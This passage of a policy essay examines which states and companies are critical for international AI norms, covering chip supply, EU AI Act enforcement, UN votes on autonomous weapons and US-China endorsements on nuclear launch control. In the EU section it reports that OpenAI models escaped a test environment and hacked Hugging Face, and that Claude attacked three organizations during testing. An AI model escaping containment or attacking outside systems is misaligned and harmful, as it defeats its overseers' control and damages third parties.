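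A norm that only American developers follow would therefore buy time, perhaps three months on Raschka's index or six to seven for hacking. The true figure could be higher. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Followers also learn from the leaders' published work, and would probably slow down if the leaders stopped. But the time would still run out, and the problem would then get harder. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. (The largest open-weight models still need servers that few people own, so cloud companies could refuse to run them.)

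### Chips, machines and memory

Both powers rely partly on outside suppliers to build frontier AI. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the leading AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the fast memory the chips need. Japanese companies supply chemicals, silicon wafers and equipment that chip factories would struggle to replace.

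Any of these countries could slow the growth of AI computing power, and growth matters more than the existing stock. The United Nations University, summarizing the AI Index, puts the world's total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, growing 3.3-fold each year. At that rate, chips more than a year old provide only about 30% of the total. If supply stopped, developers would still have 17 million a year later, instead of about 56 million. Frontier training could still continue for a while. Epoch AI points out that the top laboratories do not use much of the world's AI computing power and could take over a larger share.

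Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply. Epoch also expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

The suppliers seem very unlikely to use this leverage against the United States. Taiwan depends on American military support, and ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a legal claim over where they go. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chip-making equipment in 2023 at American urging, and the target was China. For now, the United States mostly controls this leverage, so it is a poor way to enforce mutual restraint, which requires a penalty for racing that falls on both the United States and China.

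Supplier states also lose leverage when buyers get restricted chips through third countries. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, which Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. By the practical test, Malaysia is therefore a critical state for any norm that governments enforce through chips, even though few people consider it an AI power.

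Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could do more as suppliers if Washington and Beijing had already agreed on a limit. Their sales records would give each side a rough idea of how many chips the other was getting, and counting chips is much easier than inspecting software.

### The European Union's market as a test

The European Union has few frontier developers but about 450 million consumers. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the company trained it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules through its AI Office. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use these powers only if the dialogues fail.

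Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with €50 billion in sales would pay at most €1.5 billion, which might be less than it expects to gain by beating a rival to a new capability. Losing European customers could cost much more, so the power to take a model off the market is probably the stronger threat. But companies can also threaten to stay away. Apple and Meta both held AI products back from Europe in 2024, citing European rules.

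The first serious test of these powers followed accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that Claude had attacked three organizations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that investigations of both companies could open that month, though the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

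Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models at the time. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the Act as "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts something on the market. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission holds that developers must assess and reduce serious risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

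If the Commission is right, Europe can regulate how an American laboratory contains a model that no European has yet used. This would give Europe unusually strong influence, because a laboratory is unlikely to keep separate safety procedures for Europe. A company can label videos for European users alone, but a model that escapes onto the internet can attack computers anywhere. If Gori's doubts are justified, the Commission cannot regulate a model that a company keeps in-house.

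Europe can evidently obtain information from American companies, although not always on time. According to Soares, OpenAI failed to file a report that the EU AI Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The Commission also has few people to check what companies tell it. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

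A fine alone would be weak evidence that Europe can bind American developers, since a company might pay it and change nothing. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI or Anthropic changed its testing worldwide in a way that the Commission, but not Washington, had demanded, though embarrassment over the incidents could also explain the change. Europe would have failed most clearly if the companies released their best models everywhere else.

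Neither case involves a Chinese developer. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first information requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. But the Commission has less power over a company that gives its models away. It cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and a fine based on turnover is small for a company that sells little. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. European pressure therefore falls mainly on American companies, whereas pressure through chips falls mainly on Chinese ones. Together, the two could in principle penalize both powers for racing, but Washington would have to support the pressure on China and tolerate the pressure on its own companies.

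The EU also wants its example to influence other states, as South Africa's did on landmines. It may have weakened its case by delaying some of its own rules. Those for high-risk AI systems will now apply from December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Five norms

Some goals fail completely if one important state refuses, while others are divisible, so each complying state provides part of the benefit. In the last column of the table, "both" means the goal fails if either the United States or China stays out. "Singly" means either power's support would do some good without the other's, and "not needed" means other states could achieve most of the goal without either.

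| Norm | Critical states | Reason | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | All nine nuclear-armed states | A single automated launch could start a nuclear war | Both, together with the other seven |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Main users and exporters, including Russia, Ukraine, Israel, Turkey and Iran as well as the two powers | Each army that keeps humans in control prevents some harm | Singly |
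| Testing frontier models before release | United States and China; the EU for models sold there | One untested model that anyone can download defeats the goal | Both |
| Labelling AI-generated content | No single state; the EU can carry the norm | Partial labelling is useful, and companies can label content for every country at once | Not needed |
| A cap or pause on frontier training | United States and China; chip suppliers for enforcement | One developer that continues defeats the goal | Both |

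Most states have no nuclear weapons, so 65 of them could adopt the norm on automated nuclear launch and satisfy the one-third rule without changing any launch procedure. The United States and China are essential, and so is Russia, which has the largest arsenal. States with small arsenals and little warning time, such as Pakistan and North Korea, may be harder to persuade than the two AI powers. The main reason to automate a launch is the fear that an enemy's first strike will kill a country's leaders before they can respond, and that fear should be greatest in these states. Large powers have had this fear too. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

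Armed forces can build autonomous weapons without frontier AI. CNAS rates American and Chinese influence over the norms of war as only "medium" because less advanced countries can easily adapt new AI tools for battle. Many of the most likely uses would continue if the United States and China accepted limits but Russia, Ukraine and the main drone exporters refused. A norm that the exporters accepted without the United States and China could still protect people in many smaller wars, but it would do little in a war between those two countries, where acceptance by both would be critical.

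China is critical to testing before release mainly because of its open-weight models. If every powerful model ran only on its developer's servers, American and European rules could cover most of the risk, since the leading models are American and foreign developers want European customers. But anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model without going through either jurisdiction. The United States could still achieve a more modest goal alone, which is to give other governments early warning. American developers usually reach a new capability first, so tests of their models could reveal it some months before a downloadable version appears. Other governments could then repair vulnerable software or prepare their hospitals, even if they could not stop the release.

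Labelling is the norm that depends least on the two powers. Since August 2026, the EU has required chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and companies to label deepfakes and add marks to AI-generated content that other software can detect. The European Commission (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, and more than 180 organizations have signed a code of practice on how to comply. China already supports the norm and has had its own labelling rules since September 2025, but the European rules would give companies a reason to label content even if China had none. A company that must mark images for European users may find it simplest to mark them for everyone. The worst gap in the norm is that people who want to deceive others can use an open-weight image generator and remove the marks, even if their government supports labelling.

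A cap or pause on frontier training needs both the United States and China, but American participation matters more. If the United States stopped alone, the most advanced models would not improve until Chinese developers caught up, which might take several months. Advancing further could take them longer still, because China has a tenth of the world's computing power. If China stopped alone, American developers would carry on as before. Chinese restraint therefore matters mostly because the United States is unlikely to hold back for long without it.

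Other countries would become more important the longer a pause lasted. If the 18% share outside the two powers applies to the AI Index's total, those countries have computing power equivalent to about three million H100s. This computing power is scattered, and American companies probably own much of it, but a rich government could assemble enough to train a powerful model. The two powers may be the only critical states for a six-month pause, but a ten-year pause would probably also need the Gulf states and much of Europe and Asia.

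### Companies as critical actors

Norms can apply to companies as well as states, since "frontier developer" can be an identity just as "liberal state" can. For some AI norms, a list of critical companies would be more useful than a list of critical states. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five could enforce a cap on training by refusing to provide computing power for larger runs, and they could refuse to host untested models.

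The heads of several leading developers have already endorsed slower development. After the escapes from testing, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an essay for a pause that would let safety research catch up. Soares reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. If these companies were states, most of the critical states would have endorsed the norm within days. The executives' support may also carry some moral weight, since they stand to profit from moving fast, although a sceptic could reply that they have good reason to freeze a race their companies are leading.

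Endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. The companies face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two governments. Competition law makes the dilemma harder to escape, because rivals that agree to limit output may be breaking the law unless a government approves. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that even staff at AI laboratories "feel powerless to control the pace of change". Soares names no Chinese executive among the supporters. The companies could make it easier for governments to agree on a pause, but they probably could not maintain one on their own.

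Companies can do more by themselves for testing and labelling, because they run the tests and add the labels, and doing either burdens them much less than stopping work would. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents. If the handful of companies with the best models all tested them before release, the norm would cover most of the AI people use, even in countries that don't require testing by law. But open-weight developers would still have to join, and a company can abandon a voluntary promise when a rival pulls ahead.

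Companies matter much less to the two military norms. Governments decide how to launch nuclear weapons, and a contractor that refused to automate the process would probably lose the work to another. Many firms can write software for an autonomous drone, so one company's refusal would rarely stop an army from getting one.

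## Have any AI norms passed a third of states, and did others follow?

Several AI texts have the support of more than 65 states, a third of the UN's 193 members, but none has clearly started a cascade. In a cascade, later states join faster than the early ones did, and without pressure at home. Identifying one requires knowing when each state joined, and preferably why, not just how many joined.

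Nearly all the numbers below also count endorsements, not adoptions.

| Text | Date | States | Share of 193 | United States / China | The count afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague summit on military AI | Feb 2023 | about 60 | 31% | in / in | new text in 2024 |
| US-led Political Declaration on military AI | Nov 2023 | 31, later 58 | 16%, later 30% | in / out | fast for a few weeks, then slow |
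| UN Assembly: safe and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | 193, by consensus | 100% | in / in | cannot grow |
| UN Assembly: building AI capacity | July 2024 | 193, by consensus | 100% | in / in | cannot grow |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Sept 2024 | 9, and the EU | 5% | signed / out | under 20 states by the end of 2025 |
| Seoul summit on military AI | Sept 2024 | 61 | 32% | in / out | new text in 2026 |
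| Paris AI summit | Feb 2025 | about 60 | 31% | out / in | little change |
| UN Assembly: military AI | Dec 2025 | 167 | 87% | voted no / did not oppose | close to the 2024 level |
| UN Assembly: autonomous weapons | Dec 2025 | 164 | 85% | voted no / abstained | 163 in committee in 2026 |
| A Coruña summit on military AI | Feb 2026 | 35 | 18% | out / out | no surge |
| New Delhi AI summit | Feb 2026 | 88 | about 45% | in / in | no surge |

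(The New Delhi figure includes a few international organizations.)

### Texts that everyone adopted at once

The UN General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote in 2024. The United States led the one on safe and trustworthy AI, and China led the one on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Each country supported the other's text. Neither resolution is binding or covers military uses.

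By a simple count, each resolution passed a third of states and reached all of them on its first day. All 193 governments may have liked the text for their own reasons, or 70 might have wanted it and the other 123 gone along because the 70 did. Only the second case would be evidence of something like a cascade, but the record would be the same in both, with 193 members, one date and no objections. Because no state joined later, there is also no way to check whether later states joined faster.

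The lists of co-sponsors are slightly more useful, because co-sponsoring takes a little more effort than staying silent. More than 120 governments co-sponsored the American text and more than 140 the Chinese one. But governments co-sponsor before the Assembly acts, so the lists stop growing at the point when a cascade should begin.

Consensus also pushes the wording toward whatever the least willing government can accept. In September 2026, an expert group on autonomous weapons agreed on a text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That number is the CCW's entire membership, which includes the United States, China and Russia and amounts to two-thirds of the UN's members. Løvold calls the group's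 report "heavily watered-down", and eleven weeks later the same 128 states could not agree to use the word "negotiate".

### Declarations that states join one by one

The US-led Political Declaration is a better test because governments endorsed it at different times. It sets out voluntary commitments on the military use of AI, such as keeping it within international law. The number of endorsing states rose from 31 to about 47 during November 2023, and reached 58 a year later. Endorsements therefore slowed, whereas in a cascade they would have sped up. Since the total stopped seven short of a third, the slowdown doesn't contradict the one-third rule. But the shortfall shows that sponsorship by the strongest AI power was not enough to bring in a third of states.

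About 60 states endorsed the text from the military AI summit at The Hague and 61 endorsed the one from Seoul, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, endorsed its text. The drop is discouraging for supporters, although it does not mean that any state withdrew, because each summit produced a new text. The United States and China both endorsed the Hague text, only the United States endorsed the Seoul one, and neither endorsed the one from A Coruña. According to press reports at the time, tension between Washington and its European allies made some governments hesitate to sign.

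That would fit the idea that governments consider how influential earlier adopters are rather than how many there are. But this evidence comes from only three summits, and their texts differed.

About 60 states endorsed the statement from the Paris AI summit, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later, 88 states and organizations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The American signature may have drawn others in, but the New Delhi text was also easy to sign because its commitments were voluntary and much of it concerned access to AI and economic growth. Most endorsements of both texts came within days, so states were signing as a group more than following one another.

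The Council of Europe convention is the only binding treaty in the table, and it is the furthest from reaching a third of states. It requires members to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Nine states and the European Union signed on the first day, and fewer than 20 states had signed by the end of 2025. Even if each of the EU's 27 members counted separately, the total would have been below 50. The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified the treaty.

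### Four years of votes on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons provide the best evidence, because the UN General Assembly has taken up the issue every year since 2023 and governments can change their votes. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, votes in the autumn. The full Assembly votes afterward, and did so in December in each of the first three years.

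| Year | First Committee: for–against–abstaining | Full Assembly: for–against–abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | yes | abstained | no |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | yes | abstained | no |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | no | abstained | no |
| 2026 | 163 for | – | – | – | – |

(The 2026 row has only the number of supporters in committee, from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.)

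Yes votes in the full Assembly rose by 14 in 2024, but most of the rise came from better attendance rather than growing support for the norm. The records of each state's vote, in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), show that 26 states did not vote on 22 December 2023, compared with nine a year later. Of the 21 states that newly voted yes in 2024, 17 had not voted the year before. The other four, Madagascar, Mali, Niger and the United Arab Emirates, switched from a no or an abstention.

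Seven states went the other way, from yes to abstaining: Nicaragua, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. Among the states that voted both times, support therefore fell by three. The six European countries are all close to the war in Ukraine or fighting in it, and probably did not want to limit a weapon they might need. Four of them later left the landmine treaty for much the same reason. The abstentions did not spread, and of the seven states, only Poland and Nicaragua abstained again in 2025.

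Support in the committee also barely changed. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* gives 164 votes in favour at the start, in 2023, and three years later there were 163. Support had little room to grow. If about 85% of states support a text the first time they vote on it, no more than about 30 remain to follow, and some of those are small countries that miss many votes. Most of the others have a reason to refuse. Russia, Israel, Turkey, Iran and China, for example, all make armed drones.

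### What happened when Washington changed its vote

The clearest shift came from the United States, which voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and no in 2025. It made the same switch on a separate, general resolution on military AI, which it said it opposed because the text could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It also voted against a new resolution on human control of AI in nuclear command, which passed 118 to 9.

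Hardly any governments followed the United States, which suggests that its opinion does not carry great weight with them. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, Burundi joined the United States in opposing the autonomous weapons text, Israel moved from abstaining to voting no, and Argentina abstained. Support for the text fell from 166 votes to 164. On military AI, support in committee rose from 165 votes in 2024 to 166 in 2025, although the United States had changed sides.

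This looks inconsistent with the poor result at A Coruña two months later, where only 35 countries signed after Washington stayed out. The difference may be that voting for a UN resolution is routine. A government repeats its vote from the year before, usually along with its regional group, and few people notice, so American disapproval may matter little. It may matter much more when a government signs a summit declaration, because the government has to make a fresh decision and put its name on a short list.

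China's position is less clear than America's. It abstained on autonomous weapons in all three recorded votes, so it has neither accepted the majority's text nor campaigned against it. In 2022 it told the CCW that some autonomous weapons were "unacceptable", but its definition covered only lethal systems that act without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately and can learn to exceed their instructions. Few armies would want such weapons, so China could support a ban on those terms and give up almost nothing.

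### From asking for views to asking for a treaty

The annual vote does contain one encouraging sign for campaigners, which is that support held steady while the text became more demanding. In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report, and put the subject on the next year's agenda. In 2024 it set up talks in New York open to every state, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reported. The talks gave a voice to the about 65 UN members that do not belong to the CCW. In 2025 the Assembly called on the CCW's members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

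A government could vote for all three resolutions without changing anything about its weapons. The number of governments that want binding rules is a better measure of the norm. Stop Killer Robots put that number at 98 during the November 2026 conference, though Jurist describes these states as "supporting or open to negotiating" a binding instrument, which is a little weaker than wanting one. The 98 states make up 51% of UN members, well past a third, but are 65 fewer than voted for the resolution a month earlier.

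This number has grown quickly, and the call for a ban resembles a cascade more than any other AI norm in this record. In 2020 Human Rights Watch counted 30 governments that had called for a ban since the campaign began in 2013, or about four a year. If the two counts measured the same thing, 68 more joined in the next six years, or about eleven a year.

There are problems with calling the increase a tipping point. The two counts measure different things, because a government that is merely open to negotiations would not have been on the 2020 list. Many states also moved in groups. At a conference in Costa Rica in February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments together called for a binding treaty. About half of them had already backed a ban, but that one meeting may still account for a good part of the increase. Caribbean states met again in Trinidad and Tobago that September.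 The norm seems to have tipped within one region.

The last problem is that domestic pressure may have won over some governments. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition with member organizations in many countries, still asks supporters to lobby their own politicians. In some of the smaller states the local campaign must be tiny, and those governments were more likely following their neighbors. Nobody seems to have sorted the 98 by whether a domestic campaign came first, so for now the rise in support is equally consistent with a cascade and with a persistent, well-organized campaign winning over one government after another.

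### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, was supposed to turn this support into negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting them. On the first day Russia blocked the agenda, this time over the European Union's right to speak. According to Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and spent the whole week meeting informally (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

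Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. Løvold describes how the proposal was then weakened. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody in the room seemed able to explain. Later that night it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations.

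The conference gave an expert group until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status is undecided. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel as another opponent of binding measures.

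Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, which promotes international law and publishes Løvold's newsletter, told the Associated Press that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The Swiss view has a little merit, because the group previously had to draft elements of an instrument and now has to draft the instrument itself. But any one member can still reject the draft.

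The failure reflects the CCW's voting rule more than the norm itself. Roughly half of the world's governments did not change their view of a treaty between Monday and Saturday, but the United States and Russia showed that they can keep that view out of a text that needs their consent.

### Are states going elsewhere?

By early December no government appeared to have announced separate talks, although campaigners were asking for them. According to Deen, Rauf thinks the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it stays blocked, but expects them to wait for the results of the 2027–2028 talks first. He calls the separate talks an "Oslo Process", after the negotiations outside the CCW that led to the cluster munitions ban.

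Canada announced its own talks on banning landmines, and Norway on banning cluster munitions, when only about 30 states supported each ban. More than three times as many support a treaty on autonomous weapons, but no government is willing to host talks, so a shortage of supporters isn't what is holding the treaty back.

One obstacle is that the new mandate gives cautious governments a respectable reason to wait until the end of 2028. Another is that most of the leading states are outside NATO. Of the seven that proposed negotiations in October, only Belgium is a member. Canada and Norway, both NATO members, were able to tell their allies that a ban was compatible with Western defense. That argument is harder to make now that drones account for much of the killing in Ukraine. American Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom Deen quotes, called drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation".

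A coalition could build on the talks in New York, which already include every UN member. The General Assembly could order negotiations by a vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for recommendations on peace and security, and abstentions don't count. If all 98 states voted yes, they would win as long as no more than 49 voted no. Only six voted no on autonomous weapons in 2025. More would surely oppose a treaty, but only a large shift would stop the majority from getting one.

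Such a treaty would also allow a proper test for a cascade, because states would sign and ratify it one at a time. The most informative signatures would be from states outside the 98, especially those that buy or export armed drones.

Waiting until 2028 could also make a ban harder to agree on. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to choose and strike targets by themselves have appeared in a few conflicts, but that armies have not yet deployed them widely. A government that owns no such weapons gives up little by signing a ban, though many more armies may own them by 2028.

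## How far joint US–Chinese endorsements count

On 20 November 2026, as the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons neared its end, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on a rule for military AI. Humans would have to be involved in any major military action. If both governments hold that rule, the two leading AI powers have endorsed a norm together, as they had done a few times since 2023. Five tests help to show how much such an endorsement is worth:

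- Did the two governments agree on a text, or did each only publish its own readout?
- Have both confirmed the same commitment in public?
- Is the rule specific enough that a government could clearly break it?
- Did either government accept a cost?
- What did the two do afterwards, and did other states adopt the rule?

Two governments can confirm a commitment without an agreed text if their readouts match. It also matters whether the commitment requires a government to give something up, because it may only be describing what it already does. Later conduct is the best evidence, but it takes time to appear, and a government may act as it promised for unrelated reasons.

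| Endorsement | Agreed text | Confirmed by both | Clear enough to break | Cost | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, Nov 2023 | yes | yes | no | almost none | China did not sign the next summit's statement |
| Two UN resolutions, 2024 | yes | yes | hardly | almost none | American chip controls tightened |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear use, Nov 2024 | matching readouts | yes | in the extreme case | small | neither backed a UN text on the subject |
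| AI dialogue and incident channel, Sept 2026 | near-identical readouts | yes | partly | small | no published result by early December |
| Shenzhen rule on military action, Nov 2026 | no | only the United States | no settled wording | unclear | too early to judge |

### Shared texts in 2023 and 2024

The United States and China both endorsed the declaration from the first AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The declaration recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments promised to study the risks together and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances. This promise is so broad that a government would probably have to refuse to talk in order to break it.

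In the declaration, China publicly accepted that advanced AI might be catastrophic. That has some value, since governments that disagree about a danger are unlikely to agree on a rule against it. But China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, without signing the ministers' statement. One Chinese developer, Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments there, together with the leading American companies.

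The two UN resolutions of 2024 have a little more content. The American text called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, but a government can nearly always argue that its system could comply. The Chinese text called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. The United States supported it in July 2024 and added new limits on chip exports to China that December. Chinese officials could fairly call those limits discrimination, and American officials could answer that they had never agreed to give up national security controls. Both governments were able to endorse the text because it did not settle whether such controls counted as discrimination.

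The other texts that both governments accepted are the 2023 Hague text on military AI, the 2026 New Delhi declaration and the September 2026 expert report on autonomous weapons, and none of them does better on the tests.

Direct talks were less productive than the summits. American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the only one of its kind under President Biden, but published no joint text. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions.

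### The rule on nuclear launch

Both the US and Chinese governments reported that Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two readouts matched closely, so this was a joint endorsement even though neither side signed anything. China had suspended arms control talks with the United States that July over American arms sales to Taiwan, so agreeing to anything nuclear was a small concession for Beijing.

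The United States, Britain and France had already made the commitment in 2022. In its Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain promised that political leaders would control its nuclear weapons however much AI its forces used. In a joint paper for that summer's Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, all three promised human control and involvement in the same broad range of actions. In May 2024 an American arms control official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar statement, and China did so six months later.

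The United States has since gone beyond endorsement. In December 2024 Congress passed a defense law with a statement of policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human action. A later president could still change the practice, but would have to explain why. China does not appear to have published anything as detailed, so it has endorsed the norm but not visibly adopted it.

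The Lima wording is also narrower than the Western one, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 paper also covers actions that *inform* that decision, such as judging whether an attack is under way. The difference could matter in a crisis. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. Suppose a future system combined satellite and radar data without human involvement and reported to a president that an attack was certain, with five minutes left to respond. A president who then ordered a launch would have kept control of the decision in the sense of the Lima statement, but would have had almost no means of doubting the warning.

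China may have preferred the narrow version. In September 2024 it declined to endorse the text of the Seoul summit on military AI, which used the broader wording on nuclear weapons. Two months later it accepted the narrow version in Lima. This is only suggestive, because the Seoul text covered much else that China may have disliked.

Russia is the most important state that has not made a pledge about AI like those of the other four, although its nuclear doctrine implies that a human decides by giving the decision to the president. North Korea has moved in the opposite direction with a 2022 law that requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not make clear whether a machine or an officer would carry out the strike.

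The four governments that have stated the rule own about half of the world's nuclear warheads, so their restraint has some value even if the other five nuclear-armed states never join. As an illustration with invented numbers, if each of the nine had an automated system with a 0.1% chance per year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one such launch in fifty years would be about 36%. If four states removed their share of the risk by keeping a human in charge, it would fall to about 22%, which is a real improvement but leaves most of the danger in place.

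Of all AI norms, human control over nuclear launch decisions has the best claim to support from critical states, probably because it requires so little of them. Unlike a pause in frontier training, it does not create a prisoner's dilemma, because most leaders would want to keep the launch decision whatever their rivals did. The exception is a leader who expects to die in a surprise attack, but a government can address that fear in other ways, such as hiding missiles in submarines or naming a successor who can give the order.

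For the same reason, the Lima statement is weak evidence that the two powers would accept a norm that limits their AI companies. It does show that they can agree on wording while competing hard in other fields, and that China was willing to join a commitment its rivals had written. No other nuclear-armed state appears to have made the same pledge since, so there is no sign yet that the joint endorsement started a cascade among nuclear-armed states.

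### Why a state may accept the rule and vote against it

The 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command asked nuclear-armed states to keep human control over command systems that use AI and to publish policies committing them to do so. The United States and Russia voted against it, Britain and France appear to have done the same, and China appears to have abstained. If so, none of the four governments that had already stated the rule voted for the resolution.

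A government might have several reasons to accept a rule and still oppose writing it down in the United Nations, so doing both is not necessarily hypocritical.

The resolution's scope is one of them. It covered command, control *and* communications, which include satellites, radar, data links and the software that sorts warnings. Armed forces expect AI to be useful in these systems. A general could sincerely promise that no machine will order a launch and still refuse to discuss which software interprets radar data.

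Governments also have reason to keep their launch procedures secret. A government that explains exactly who must approve a launch, and through which systems, tells an enemy whom to kill and what to jam. Small arsenals are the most vulnerable, which may partly explain China's caution. China has long refused to give details of its forces, arguing that secrecy protects a weaker power.

Nuclear-armed states also distrust the General Assembly, where they have nine votes out of 193 and many other governments want to abolish nuclear weapons. A resolution that returns every year can grow more demanding, as the one on autonomous weapons did between 2023 and 2025. A government that expects this may prefer to vote no from the start. The Trump administration's general objection to central control of AI applied here too.

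Finally, a national policy is easy to change, because the government that wrote it can interpret it, make exceptions or withdraw it. The US seems to have valued this freedom even before Trump returned to office. The first version of the US-led Political Declaration on military AI, from February 2023, included a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The version that other governments endorsed that November left it out, though the commitment remained American policy.

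The vote is therefore better evidence that the nuclear powers want to decide for themselves what the rule means than that they reject it. This is a serious obstacle in Finnemore and Sikkink's account, because they expect most norms to need specific international rules before reaching a tipping point. Without such rules, one government could let AI recommend targets, assess warnings and prepare the order, another could forbid all three, and both could claim to comply.

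Some of these objections would be weaker in a smaller forum. The five recognized nuclear powers could publish a single sentence about the launch decision, without mentioning disarmament or their warning systems. They issued a similar statement in January 2022, declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine the following month and put its nuclear forces on a higher state of alert, so a shared statement does not guarantee good behavior. But the declaration gave other governments, including China's, words to quote when they urged Moscow not to use nuclear weapons.

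### The dialogue and the incident channel

The September 2026 agreement, made during Xi's state visit to Washington, is about talking rather than restraint. The tone had changed quickly. Earlier that month, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" that helped China, and Chinese state media had treated calls for a slowdown as a trick to help the United States.

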